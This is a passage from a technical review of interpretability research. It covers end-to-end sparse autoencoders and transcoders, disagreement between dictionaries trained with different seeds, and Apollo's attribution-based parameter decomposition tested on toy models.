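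A lower loss does not necessarily mean a better explanation, however. The model's predictions were much further from the original ones than with an ordinary TopK autoencoder. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder to bring them closer, the KL divergence fell by about 80% and the improvement in loss disappeared. An autoencoder that makes a model predict better than it does on its own has changed the behaviour it was supposed to explain. This supports Apollo's choice of the KL divergence, which compares the new predictions with the model's own rather than with the correct answer.

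### A short correction at the end

If the output matters only for some final adjustments, an autoencoder need not train on it from the start. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained autoencoders on reconstruction and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens:

½ (‖a − â‖² + α KL)

Karvonen reset α for every batch so that the two terms counted equally. This short fine-tuning usually did as well as training with both terms throughout, in about half the time. It removed 20–50% of the rise in loss that the autoencoder caused. Training on the KL divergence alone preserved predictions equally well but rebuilt the activations much less accurately, as Apollo had found.

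Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the autoencoder fixed and trained small additions to the language model's weight matrices. This removed 30–55% of the rise in loss. It reached the same loss as end-to-end training 2 to 20 times faster, although end-to-end training eventually did better on one of the two models they compared. But the adjusted model differs slightly from the one researchers set out to understand.

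Karvonen found that combining such corrections added little benefit, which suggests that they all repair the same error. The error also seems simple, since adding a rank-two matrix to the autoencoder's weights captured more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

This weakens Apollo's inference from the difference in performance. If such a small correction recovers much of the lost performance, most of the local latents may have been adequate, and the damage may have come from a fault they shared. But with only 20 active latents per token, fine-tuning did not match full end-to-end training, so the output may matter more in choosing latents when few can be active.

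Karvonen also compared the autoencoders on SAEBench, which tests how useful latents are for practical tasks. One test checks whether changing latents can alter the model's answer about where a city is without altering its answer about which language people speak there. Autoencoders that had trained on the output throughout scored notably lower on this and several other tests, though they increased the model's loss by about as much as the others, so they had probably learned different latents.

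Karvonen suggested that these latents might be more faithful to the model but harder to interpret. Another possible reason was the order of the training data. Local training can shuffle activations from many passages, whereas end-to-end training has to process whole passages, so it uses many related activations together. The short fine-tuning improved some scores on the same benchmark and lowered others.

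### End-to-end transcoders

Researchers have also applied output-based training to transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its latents represent the layer's computation and not just an activation. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that fine-tuning transcoders with Karvonen's method can improve a model's performance when the transcoder replaces the MLP layer.

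Work on transcoders provides further evidence that much of what a dictionary reconstructs has little effect on the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons of an MLP layer and passed the result through a small trained linear map. In several models, this preserved predictions better than transcoders did, although it reproduced the layer's output much less accurately. Adding more terms to the map improved the reconstruction but not the predictions. The comparison may favour the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly on the KL divergence, and Karvonen's results show how much a simple correction of this kind can achieve.

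In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders end to end on all four MLP layers of a small language model and found the same problems Apollo had found in 2024. The best matches between latents from different random seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output. For transcoders whose latents write to several layers, the figures were 0.35 and 0.61.

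The detours also reappeared in a new form. When transcoders replace all four MLP layers, each transcoder can receive either the activation that the original model would have produced or the one that results from the earlier transcoders, including their errors. If every transcoder computed what its MLP layer computes, the choice of input would make little difference. Bushnaq and colleagues trained one set of transcoders on each kind of input and tested both sets on both kinds.

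| Input during training | Lowest rise in loss with the same input | Rise in loss with the other input |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Activations with earlier errors | 0.32 | 1.6–2.2 |

Each set of transcoders did well only under the conditions it was trained in. The transcoders trained on activations with errors had learned to compensate for the errors of earlier transcoders. Together they imitated the model's output, but the latents of any one transcoder did not reliably describe what its MLP layer does.

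## Are features the right units? Apollo's case for decomposing parameters

Training on the output changed which latents a dictionary learned, but the dictionary still decomposed activations. In January 2025, Apollo's *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun et al.) proposed decomposing the weights instead, arguing that this would avoid several problems with sparse dictionaries. Different dictionaries trained on the same network find different latents, and they can split features without limit. They don't explain how their latents are arranged, and those latents need not connect sparsely from one layer to the next. They also handle computations spread over several heads or layers poorly. The evidence for some of these problems is much stronger than for others.

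### No single correct dictionary

Conjecture's tests in 2022 assumed that two dictionaries would agree if both had found the true features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, checked for agreement under favourable conditions. They trained two autoencoders on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and changed only the random seed. They matched the latents in the two dictionaries one-to-one, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its match's.

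Only 42% of the 32,768 latents met this standard. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. The share of latents without a match fell slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its partner in another dictionary had a similarity of 0.10.

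Agreement between dictionaries fell with size and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with the older L1 penalty also agreed more than TopK ones, which may help explain why the local autoencoders that Braun and colleagues trained on GPT-2 were so consistent.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, including Sharkey, varied the dictionary's size instead of its seed in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They wanted to know whether any size gives a complete list of units that cannot be broken down further. To test completeness, they moved latents from a dictionary of 1,536 for GPT-2 small into one of 768. Adding a latent should improve the reconstruction if it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, and worsen it if it duplicates information already there, because the same content then appears twice.

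Of the larger dictionary's 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the smaller dictionary, and adding such latents to the smaller dictionary tended to improve it. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller dictionary's squared error was 0.77 higher than the larger one's, compared with 0.48 when it was inactive. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing information, and its latents were not just coarser versions of the larger one's.

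To see whether latents could be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 meta-latents and used an average of four to reconstruct each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the explanations of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

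The sparsity penalty can produce such combinations even if the network doesn't use them. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction at right angles to the others. In a small dictionary with one latent per feature, a blue square activates two latents. If both have a value of 1, the L1 penalty is 2. A larger dictionary can give each of the nine combinations its own latent. The "blue square" latent points halfway between "blue" and "square", and its value is only 1.41. The penalty falls by 29%, although the network still has six features.

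The meta-SAE is weaker evidence than the Einstein example suggests. It explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other German physicists may be in the unexplained 45%. Its meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, so there is no more reason to treat them as the final units than there is for those latents.

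In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) undermined a different kind of evidence for dictionaries, namely that people and language models can make sense of the latents. The paper is a later version of *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, with a narrower claim. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, then tested whether a language model could use the explanation of a latent to tell where that latent was active.

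In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. Random layers can apparently preserve enough of the structure of text to produce readable latents, so readability doesn't show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned.

Heap and colleagues also found that in the trained models, latents in later layers responded to more varied tokens, as more abstract features should, while in the random models they kept responding to one or a few. The automated scores didn't reflect this difference. The gap in scores between trained and random models was also wider in small models, which fits Anthropic's more reassuring result with a one-layer transformer. So the experiment discredits the automated scores more than the latents.

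The disagreement between seeds may also matter less than it appears from the counts. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent in one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. Many reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did.

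The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and fragments of words came up much more often in their explanations. To compensate for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more.

The unstable latents pointed in different directions across seeds, but together they covered much the same part of activation space, just as different pairs of arrows can describe the same plane. This region's effective dimension is about 60% of the full space's, compared with 80% for the stable latents. The result weakens the first premise, since most of what matters to the model's output does reappear. But it also fits Apollo's view that some of a network's units have several dimensions, in which case no choice of single directions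 within them is the right one.

### Splitting without a natural end

The squared error of Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries fell with each doubling from 768 to 98,304 latents, though by smaller and smaller amounts. Overall, it dropped from 2.72 to 1.14. A dictionary would have a natural size if it stopped improving once it had all the features, but these dictionaries showed no such point. Some of the improvement came from new information, so we can't conclude from these figures alone that splitting is endless.

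Braun and colleagues make that case with a thought experiment about a layer that applies one d-dimensional linear map to its input. Take d = 2, and let the layer rotate every activation by 90 degrees:

M = (0, −1; 1, 0)

Suppose the activations all have length 1 and point in every direction equally often. A transcoder can place its latents evenly around the circle. If only one latent may be active at a time, the transcoder's accuracy on an activation depends on how close the nearest latent is to that activation.

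| Latents | Largest angle to the nearest latent | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 8 | 22.5° | 0.38 |
| 16 | 11.25° | 0.20 |
| 64 | 2.8° | 0.05 |

The error never reaches zero, so a larger transcoder is always better. A transcoder with 64 latents has 256 weights, while the layer itself has four. Someone who studied the latents one by one would find 64 rules, even though the layer has only one.

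Parameter components can't multiply in this way, because they have to add up to the original weights. One could still divide the rotation into 64 pieces, one for each latent direction v:

(2/64) M v vᵀ

These pieces add up to M, but when the input lies along v, the piece for v supplies only 1/32 of the output, and the other pieces have to supply the rest. Dividing the matrix therefore doesn't reduce the number of pieces the network needs. One component that performs the whole rotation is enough for every input, so it is the better description. Goodfire later used a language model to test this prediction about splitting.

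The example depends on activations that fill the circle evenly and on a layer that treats them all alike. In a real network, activations may cluster around a few directions, and later layers may treat the clusters differently. Separate latents could then reflect real differences.

A single large component may also be hard to understand, as Sharkey accepted in the interview with Filan. In a network that does modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face), every mechanism might be active on every input, and parameter decomposition would then return the original network. Sharkey was willing to "bite the bullet" and accept that some networks cannot be decomposed, but he thought language models were different.

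### The arrangement of the latents

In June 2024, Jake Mendel, then at Apollo, raised another problem in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs activations perfectly, and we have an exact description of what each latent means and when it is active. Using only those descriptions, we could build a new activation space by giving each latent a random direction. Mendel argued that a model could do less with this new space, because the arrangement of the original directions also carried information.

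The days of the week are the clearest example. In some language models, their directions lie on a circle in the right order. If they are evenly spaced, moving forward by two days is always a rotation of about 103 degrees. If the order were jumbled, a single rotation would generally not work for every day, although each direction would still stand for one day. Mendel also pointed to maps of latents, where related latents lie close together, and to feature splitting, which produces latents with similar directions.

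The simple account of superposition, in which overlaps between directions are only interference, doesn't explain why the Einstein latent would point in a similar direction to latents for physics. Braun and colleagues suggest that the weights explain this. If the network applies physics-related mechanisms to whatever lies along a certain direction, an activation for Einstein has to extend along that direction for those mechanisms to act on it. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

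Mendel's argument doesn't lead directly to decomposing parameters. The missing theory might replace superposition or only supplement it. In a later review of the post, Adam Scherlis agreed with the main point but objected to Mendel's concession that a description of the features might include the correlations between them. Scherlis replied that the full set of correlations is almost equivalent to the directions themselves and contains everything interesting about them. On this view, the dictionary already contains the missing information, but researchers lack a way to make sense of it.

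*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026) gives an example of how dictionaries capture geometry. A language model represents temperature along a curve, with a latent for cold weather active at one end and a latent for extreme heat at the other. Together, several latents cover the curve, so anyone who looks at them one at a time could easily miss it.

### Long circuits and Apollo's first remedies

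To understand an algorithm, researchers also need to know how the latents in one layer produce those in the next. An ordinary autoencoder's loss doesn't encourage these connections to be sparse. With 24,576 latents on each side of an MLP layer in GPT-2 small, there are 604 million possible connections, 128 times as many as the layer has weights. Doubling the size of both dictionaries quadruples the number of possible connections, even if the layer computes something as simple as the rotation above.

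Far fewer connections matter on any one input. In Leask and colleagues' dictionary of that size, about 43 latents are active at a time, and two sets of 43 have only 1,849 possible connections between them. So one answer may have a short explanation even if the whole layer does not.

Sharkey at first hoped to make the connections sparse. Sharkey's April 2024 research agenda, Sparsify, proposed training end-to-end autoencoders at every layer, then transcoders to predict each layer's latents from those of the layer before. The result would be a "decompiled" network that computes with latents throughout. Further autoencoders might then group its connections into circuits. Sharkey wanted explanations that were both accurate and short, a standard later applied to parameters. One reader was willing to bet that mild changes to sparse autoencoders would not meet this standard.

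In May, Apollo tried a method that did not use sparse dictionaries. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions and that the features merely fail to line up with its neurons. They then looked for a better set of axes in two steps:

1. They found the principal components of the activations, dropped those that hardly varied, and rescaled the others to have equal variance.
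2. They calculated how strongly each remaining direction affected the features of the next layer, using gradients. Singular value decomposition then gave them new axes, ordered by their effect, and they dropped any that had none.

Bushnaq and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards, so that each layer's axes depended on those of the layer after it. The second step would remove a direction that varied widely but that no later layer used, like the one in the earlier example. It should also leave fewer strong connections between layers. To check this, they estimated the strength of every connection and, starting with the weakest, removed as many as they could without making the network much less accurate.

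The method worked fairly well on a small transformer trained on modular addition and on an image classifier. Its directions were more relevant to the computation than principal components were, and in the image classifier they needed fewer connections. In GPT-2 small and a small model trained on children's stories, the gains mostly disappeared. The connections were sometimes sparser than those between principal components but still fairly dense, and the directions were no easier to interpret.

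One likely reason is that this method, like the singular vectors that Millidge and Black studied, finds at most one direction per dimension. If language models store many more features than dimensions, choosing better axes can't separate them all.

### From activations to weights

The theory behind this method was already about weights. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same behaviour. Suppose two neurons always have the same value a, and a later neuron adds them together with weights w₁ and w₂. Its input from them is (w₁ + w₂)a, so the weights 3 and 1 have the same effect as 0 and 4. Whether the first weight is 3 or 0 is an accident of training, so an explanation of the network doesn't need to account for it.

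Bushnaq and colleagues identified three sources of this freedom. The first is linear dependence between activations, as in this example. The second is linear dependence between the gradients that reach a layer, so later layers respond to fewer combinations of its outputs than it could produce. The third arises when several ReLUs are on for exactly the same inputs. Together they then act like a linear layer, which leaves some room to mix their weights without changing the result.

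To measure the total freedom, they adapted a quantity from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with models of this kind. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of weight settings whose loss is below ε. The learning coefficient describes how quickly this region shrinks as ε falls:

λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε)

For a single weight w with loss w², the region runs from −√ε to √ε, so V is proportional to the square root of ε and λ is ½. If the loss does not depend on w, V does not change with ε and λ is 0. Twice λ therefore gives the number of weights that affect the loss, which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Bushnaq and colleagues call this the effective parameter count.

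For this measurement, they changed the loss to compare each network's outputs with those of the original, because two networks can make the same number of mistakes and still compute different things. They also kept ε above zero to ignore differences small enough to be noise, but did not know how to choose its value. They conjectured that an ideal description of a network would need only as many parameters as the effective count.

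In *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim, also at Apollo, made the related demand that a model's features be a property of its weights, recognisable without the full dataset. The features in toy models have this property, and Heimersheim asked whether sparse autoencoder latents do too.

Bushnaq and Mendel's *Circuits in superposition* (2024) considered how to compress many small neural circuits into one larger network. Braun and colleagues concluded from it that a network can't have more mechanisms than parameters, a limit that dictionaries lack. According to Apollo Research's post about the parameter paper, the number of rank-one pieces that fit into a layer grows roughly in proportion to its number of weights. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million weights but only 768 singular directions. Decomposing weights therefore allows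 superposition, which the Local Interaction Basis had ruled out.

Meanwhile, Sharkey kept working on dictionaries, and in August 2024 posted one piece on autoencoders as a way of compressing activations and another on breaking latents down with meta-SAEs. Sharkey told Filan that the parameter paper combined Sharkey's own doubts about dictionaries with Bushnaq's ideas about how to decompose a network. Other researchers soon tried something similar. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) cites both the parameter paper and *Circuits in superposition*, and thanks Braun for comments.

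### Steps spread over heads and layers

Sharkey's work on attention was another reason to look beyond dictionaries. With Chris Mathwin, Keith Wynroe and Felix Biggs, Sharkey had tried to decompose what attention heads do. They could always make some progress by adding an autoencoder in one place or a transcoder in another, but Sharkey found this unsatisfying because each new kind of layer seemed to need its own adaptation. Sharkey wanted a method that would work on any network without changes.

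A network's parts need not match the steps of its algorithm. Braun and colleagues cite evidence that computations can be spread across attention heads and that some representations span several layers. They imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. A dictionary trained on one layer would capture at most part of this fact. But if all the network's weights are written as one long list, the weights that store the fact can be represented as a single vector of the same length, whatever type of layer they belong to.

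*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from Apollo, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many universities, appeared the same month. The parameter paper refers readers to it for further problems with dictionaries.

This premise is more convincing as an objection to dictionaries trained on single layers than to dictionaries in general, because researchers had already built versions that read from or write to several layers. Apollo's own method was not fully neutral between layers either. It measured a component's simplicity by adding up the ranks of its matrices in each layer, so a network that does something across two layers may get a worse score than one that does the same thing in a single layer. Braun and colleagues acknowledged this problem but did not yet have a replacement for the measure.

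### What counts as a feature

Elhage and colleagues had considered three definitions of a feature in 2022. Braun and colleagues found a fault in each.

| A feature is... | Problem |
|---|---|
| Any function of the input | "Cat or car" counts as much as "cat" |
| A property that people can interpret | Leaves out concepts that people don't yet understand |
| A property to which a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron | Defines what is in one network by what is in another, and may not cover features with several dimensions |

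Apollo's researchers proposed that a feature is a property of the input that activates particular mechanisms. A mechanism is a step in the network's algorithm, and a good set of mechanisms explains the network with the fewest and simplest steps possible on each input. Under this definition, one has to find the mechanisms before one can identify the features.

To see how this excludes "cat or car", suppose that out of 1,000 pictures, 50 show a cat, another 50 show a car and none shows both. The network needs one rank-one piece of machinery to process cats and another to process cars. If the two pieces are separate mechanisms, each is active on 50 pictures, for a total of 100 uses of a rank-one piece. If they are combined into one mechanism, both are active on all 100 cat and car pictures, for a total of 200 uses. The separate mechanisms therefore give the shorter description.

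The answer could be different in another network. A driving system might have one step that brakes for anything in the road. "Cat or car" would then be part of a property that activates a real mechanism, even if the system also had separate mechanisms for recognising cats and cars. This seems right, since the definition is meant to describe what a particular network does, not which concepts people find natural.

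This definition is also no more certain than the method for finding mechanisms. Sharkey told Filan that a natural network might not have one true decomposition. The shortest and simplest explanation might just be the kind people prefer. If so, a different measure of simplicity could produce different mechanisms and therefore different features, and decompositions might disagree with each other as dictionaries do.

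### The case for staying with activations

The disagreement matters only for some uses of a dictionary. Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to show, for example, that the model would never lie. A dictionary that changes with the random seed is a serious problem for that purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model or detect one concept needs only a latent that works. Paulo and Belrose accordingly describe a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space, and Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes on the task at hand.

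By this standard, dictionaries have had real successes. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used transcoders to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered particular prompts. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, latents for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". Swapping in latents for California made it answer "Sacramento". The latents could write to several later layers, which partly answers the objection about steps spread over layers. But the paper took the attention patterns as given, and each explanation covered only one prompt, so it did not provide the general account of the network that Apollo wanted.

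The instability may also be partly fixable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and used the most reproducible ones to start a new dictionary. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and did about as well on the practical tests in SAEBench. But the training made some latents less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

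*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders trained on a tenth of the usual data came close to those trained on all of it on most measures, but did not necessarily learn the same features. This is a practical problem for detecting a rare concept, because one dictionary may lack a latent for it that another has.

Many researchers continue to build on sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Coding*, an online list of work in the area, includes a position paper in which Xiangchen Song and colleagues urge the field to prioritize consistent features. It also includes Prisma, a toolkit that Sharkey co-authored for applying interpretability methods to images and video.

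Parameter decomposition was far less developed when Apollo made its case. Braun and colleagues said their method needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings to use on anything larger than toy models. But they argued that explaining a whole network with dictionaries might not take any less compute, since it would require a dictionary for every layer and another method to find the connections between them.

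## What is a mechanism? Attribution-based parameter decomposition

There are endless ways to write one set of weights as a sum of others, so decomposing a network's weights requires a rule for choosing among them. In January 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed one, along with a method that applies it, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew, much as Conjecture had tested sparse autoencoders on planted features.

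### Faithful, minimal and simple

The N weights of a network can be listed as a vector in N-dimensional space, and Braun and colleagues call this vector θ*. A parameter component is another vector in the same space, so it has a value for every weight and could run as a network itself. A mechanism should lie somewhere between the zero vector, which does nothing, and θ*, which does everything the network does.

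Braun and colleagues define a network's mechanisms as a set of components that is faithful, minimal and simple. Faithful means that the components add up to θ*. Minimal means that as few of them as possible are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input. Simple means that each component uses as little computational machinery as possible, measured by rank, the number of independent directions a matrix responds to. A rank-one matrix reads from one direction and writes to one direction.

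Dropping any of the three requirements would let in a useless decomposition:

| Decomposition | Fault |
|---|---|
| The whole network as one component | Not simple |
| Every weight as its own component | Not minimal, because almost every input needs most of them |
| A separately trained specialist network for each task | Not faithful, because the specialists don't add up to θ* |

Adding one more component, equal to θ* minus the sum of the others, would make the total correct. One specialist would still be enough for each input, even though none of the specialists had anything to do with how the original network works. Braun and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the inactive components can be removed partly or completely, in any combination, without changing the output. The specialists fail this test because the extra component cancels them only when all of them are present in full.

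This condition assumes that mechanisms combine by addition in weight space. Braun and colleagues found this approximately true of their toy networks and regard it as an open empirical question for real ones.

### The shortest description

The three requirements come from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest. Here the description specifies which components the network uses on each input and how much each one matters.

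Suppose there are 128 rank-one components, and recording how much one of them matters takes 8 bits. Recording this for all 128 takes 1,024 bits. If only five matter on a given input, listing those five is shorter. Each needs 7 bits to identify it, since 2⁷ is 128, and 8 bits to record its importance, so the five take 75 bits in total.

A component of higher rank still needs only one identifying number, but it needs a separate importance value for each rank. With C components and α bits per value, the description length for an input x is

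L(x) = Σ (log₂C + α · rank(P_c))

where the sum runs over the active components and the rank adds up across layers. The log₂C term charges for the number of active components, so it rewards minimality. The α term charges for their total rank, so it rewards simplicity.

This formula also determines when two rank-one pieces should count as one mechanism. With the same numbers as before, the costs in bits are:

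| | Both pieces active | One piece active |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate components | 30 | 15 |
| One component of rank two | 23 | 23 |

Merging the two components gives a shorter description if both are active on more than 53% of the inputs that use either. A larger α raises this threshold, and at a large enough α every component has rank one. With α at zero, all the components merge into the original network. Braun and colleagues therefore treat α as setting the resolution of the decomposition, so even the ideal version of their definition does not determine a single set of mechanisms.

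What counts as a mechanism also depends on the data. Filan asked Sharkey whether APD would treat a car's steering wheel and speedometer as one mechanism, since both are always in use when the car is moving. Sharkey replied that it depends on which function of the car one wants to explain. One can remove the speedometer if it doesn't affect how someone gets from A to B. But Sharkey agreed that APD can only separate two mechanisms if the data include inputs that use one without the other.

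### The algorithm

APD starts with random components and improves them by gradient descent. Each training step has four parts:

1. Run the original network on an input and calculate the gradient of each output with respect to the weights.
2. Use the gradients to estimate how much each component matters. This estimate is the component's attribution.
3. Add up only the k components with the largest attributions, and run the input through a network with those weights.
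4. Adjust the components to reduce the three losses below.

For a network with d outputs, the attribution of component P_c is

A_c(x) = √( (1/d) Σₒ (∇fₒ · P_c)² )

where ∇fₒ is the gradient of output o. The product ∇fₒ · P_c estimates how much that output would change if one removed the component. Testing every combination of removals directly would take far too long. In practice, Braun and colleagues choose the components with the largest attributions across a whole batch of inputs, so k is only an average and some inputs can use more components than others.

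The losses are

Faithfulness: ‖θ* − Σ P_c‖²

Minimality: D( f(x, θ*), f(x, Σ s_c P_c) )

Simplicity: Σ s_c Σ |λ|ᵖ

Here s_c is 1 for the selected components and 0 for the rest, D measures the difference between two outputs, and the λ's are the singular values of a component's matrices. APD minimises a weighted sum of the three losses.

The minimality loss trains the selected components to reproduce the network's output without the others. It doesn't count components, because k already fixes their number. Sharkey explained to Filan why this should make components specialise. If two components both help compute one feature, one will usually have a slightly larger attribution. On inputs where only that one is selected, training pushes it to compute the rest of the feature too, which further increases its attribution relative to the other.

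Rank is a whole number, so gradient descent can't reduce it gradually. The simplicity loss replaces rank with the Schatten norm, which raises each singular value to a power p of at most 1 and adds up the results. With p at 0.9, a matrix with one singular value of 1 has a penalty of 1. A matrix of the same overall size with two singular values of 0.71 has a penalty of 1.46, so training favours the lower rank. The L1 penalty does much the same for the latents of a sparse autoencoder. To avoid a singular value decomposition at every step, Braun and colleagues store each component as a sum of rank-one pieces and use the sizes of those pieces in place of the singular values.

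Training the selected components to match only the final output could also let them reach it by a different route from the original network's, as Apollo's end-to-end autoencoders had done. In the larger experiments, Braun and colleagues therefore trained them to match some hidden activations too. They didn't want to match all of them, because in theory unused components add noise that the network later filters out, but they had no principled way to choose which.

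### Five features in two dimensions

The first test uses Elhage and colleagues' toy model:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

With five sparse features and two hidden dimensions, the columns of W form a pentagon. Suppose they are exactly 72 degrees apart, each with a squared length of 1.447, and that every entry of b is −0.447:

W₁ = (1.20, 0), W₂ = (0.37, 1.14), W₃ = (−0.97, 0.71), W₄ = (−0.97, −0.71), W₅ = (0.37, −1.14)

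For a network input with feature 1 at strength 1 and the others at zero, the table compares the full matrix with one that keeps column 1 and sets the other four columns to zero.

| Output | Full matrix, before and after bias | Column 1 only, before and after bias | After ReLU, both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.447, 1 | 1.447, 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.447, 0 | 0, −0.447 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | −1.171, −1.618 | 0, −0.447 | 0 |

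The two matrices give the same output. On this input, the other four columns contribute only interference, which the bias and the ReLU remove.

Braun and colleagues therefore take the five single-column matrices as the ground truth mechanisms. These matrices add up to W, each has rank one, and processing an input usually requires only those whose features are present. The biases count as one extra component that is always active, because APD doesn't decompose them.

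Gradient attributions identify the right column here but overestimate its importance. If feature 1 has a strength of 0.9, output 1 is 0.86, and removing column 1 lowers it by 0.86. The gradient estimate is 2.6, because W appears twice in the formula and the output depends on the square of the column's length. The other four columns have attributions of exactly zero. The overestimate does no harm here because APD only ranks the components.

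Singular value decomposition, which Millidge and Black had applied to GPT-2's weights, could not find these five parts. W has only two rows, so it has at most two singular values. One valid decomposition splits W into its rows, with the horizontal coordinates of all five columns in one piece and the vertical coordinates in the other. An input with feature 2 then uses both pieces. The two singular values are also equal, so any pair of perpendicular axes would be equally valid.

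The nonzero columns of the single-column matrices point in five directions in the plane, but the matrices are linearly independent as vectors in weight space, which has ten dimensions because W has ten entries. A decomposition of the weights can therefore include all five as separate components.

### The first results

Braun and colleagues trained APD on this model and on a larger one with 40 features and 10 hidden dimensions. They scored the results with mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), the metric from Conjecture's 2022 report. Here it compares each column of W with the corresponding column of the component that matches it best. They also measured the length of that component's column as a fraction of the original's.

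| Model | MMCS | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |

The directions are almost perfect, but these scores can't show that APD separated the features. A single component equal to all of W would score 1 on both measures, since each of its columns matches the original exactly. The evidence for separation comes from plots of the small model's components, which show that each component corresponds to a different feature.

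The length ratios show that the components are 7–11% too short, which Braun and colleagues compare to shrinkage in sparse autoencoders. Since the components still add up to W, the missing part of each column must be spread over other components. They suspect interference is the cause.

The pentagon shows how this could happen. When features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, the real network wrongly outputs 0.447 for feature 2 and zero for everything else. With only the two correct columns, every output is zero. To reproduce the network's mistake, APD has to use column 2 as well, or mix a little of it into the components for features 1 and 3.

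The small model was hard to train and worked only when Braun and colleagues calculated the attributions from the components instead of the original network. This change didn't help elsewhere. They started the larger model with 50 components for 40 features so that some could become inactive, like the spare latents in Conjecture's dictionaries.

Filan suggested that APD was almost a sparse autoencoder for the network itself. Sharkey agreed that the two have a lot in common, since both try to describe a network with as few objects as possible at a time, but felt "much more satisfied" with APD because it describes the computation rather than its results.

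### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

The toy model of superposition mostly stores features. For a test involving more computation, Braun and colleagues trained a network with only 50 neurons to turn each of 100 inputs xᵢ into xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). Each input was zero 99% of the time and otherwise fell between −1 and 1.

The network has a residual stream, like a transformer. A fixed random matrix W_E gives each feature a direction in this 1,000-dimensional stream. The neurons read from the stream and add their results to it, and the transpose of W_E then reads out the 100 outputs. The stream carries xᵢ forward, so the neurons only need to compute the ReLU.

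The trained network spread each function over several neurons and treated all 100 inputs about equally. Its loss was lower than that of the obvious solution, which is to give one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignore the other 50. It was not very precise, giving about 1.6 instead of 2 when one input was 1.

Braun and colleagues called this behaviour compressed computation. They avoided the established term "computation in superposition" because they suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparse inputs than that theory predicts.

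They then applied APD to the neurons' input and output weights, starting with 130 components. For each of the 100 functions, they found a component that used the same neurons as the original network, in similar proportions.

To check that the components worked separately, the researchers removed half of them at random. The output barely changed as long as they kept the components for the features that were present, but the error was much larger when those components were among the ones removed. This test is more convincing than the comparison of weights because it tests the claim that an inactive mechanism is unnecessary.

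Both versions of the test also revealed mistakes. The errors fell into two groups because some components also helped compute a second function. Removing such a component sometimes caused a large error even when its main function was not in use.

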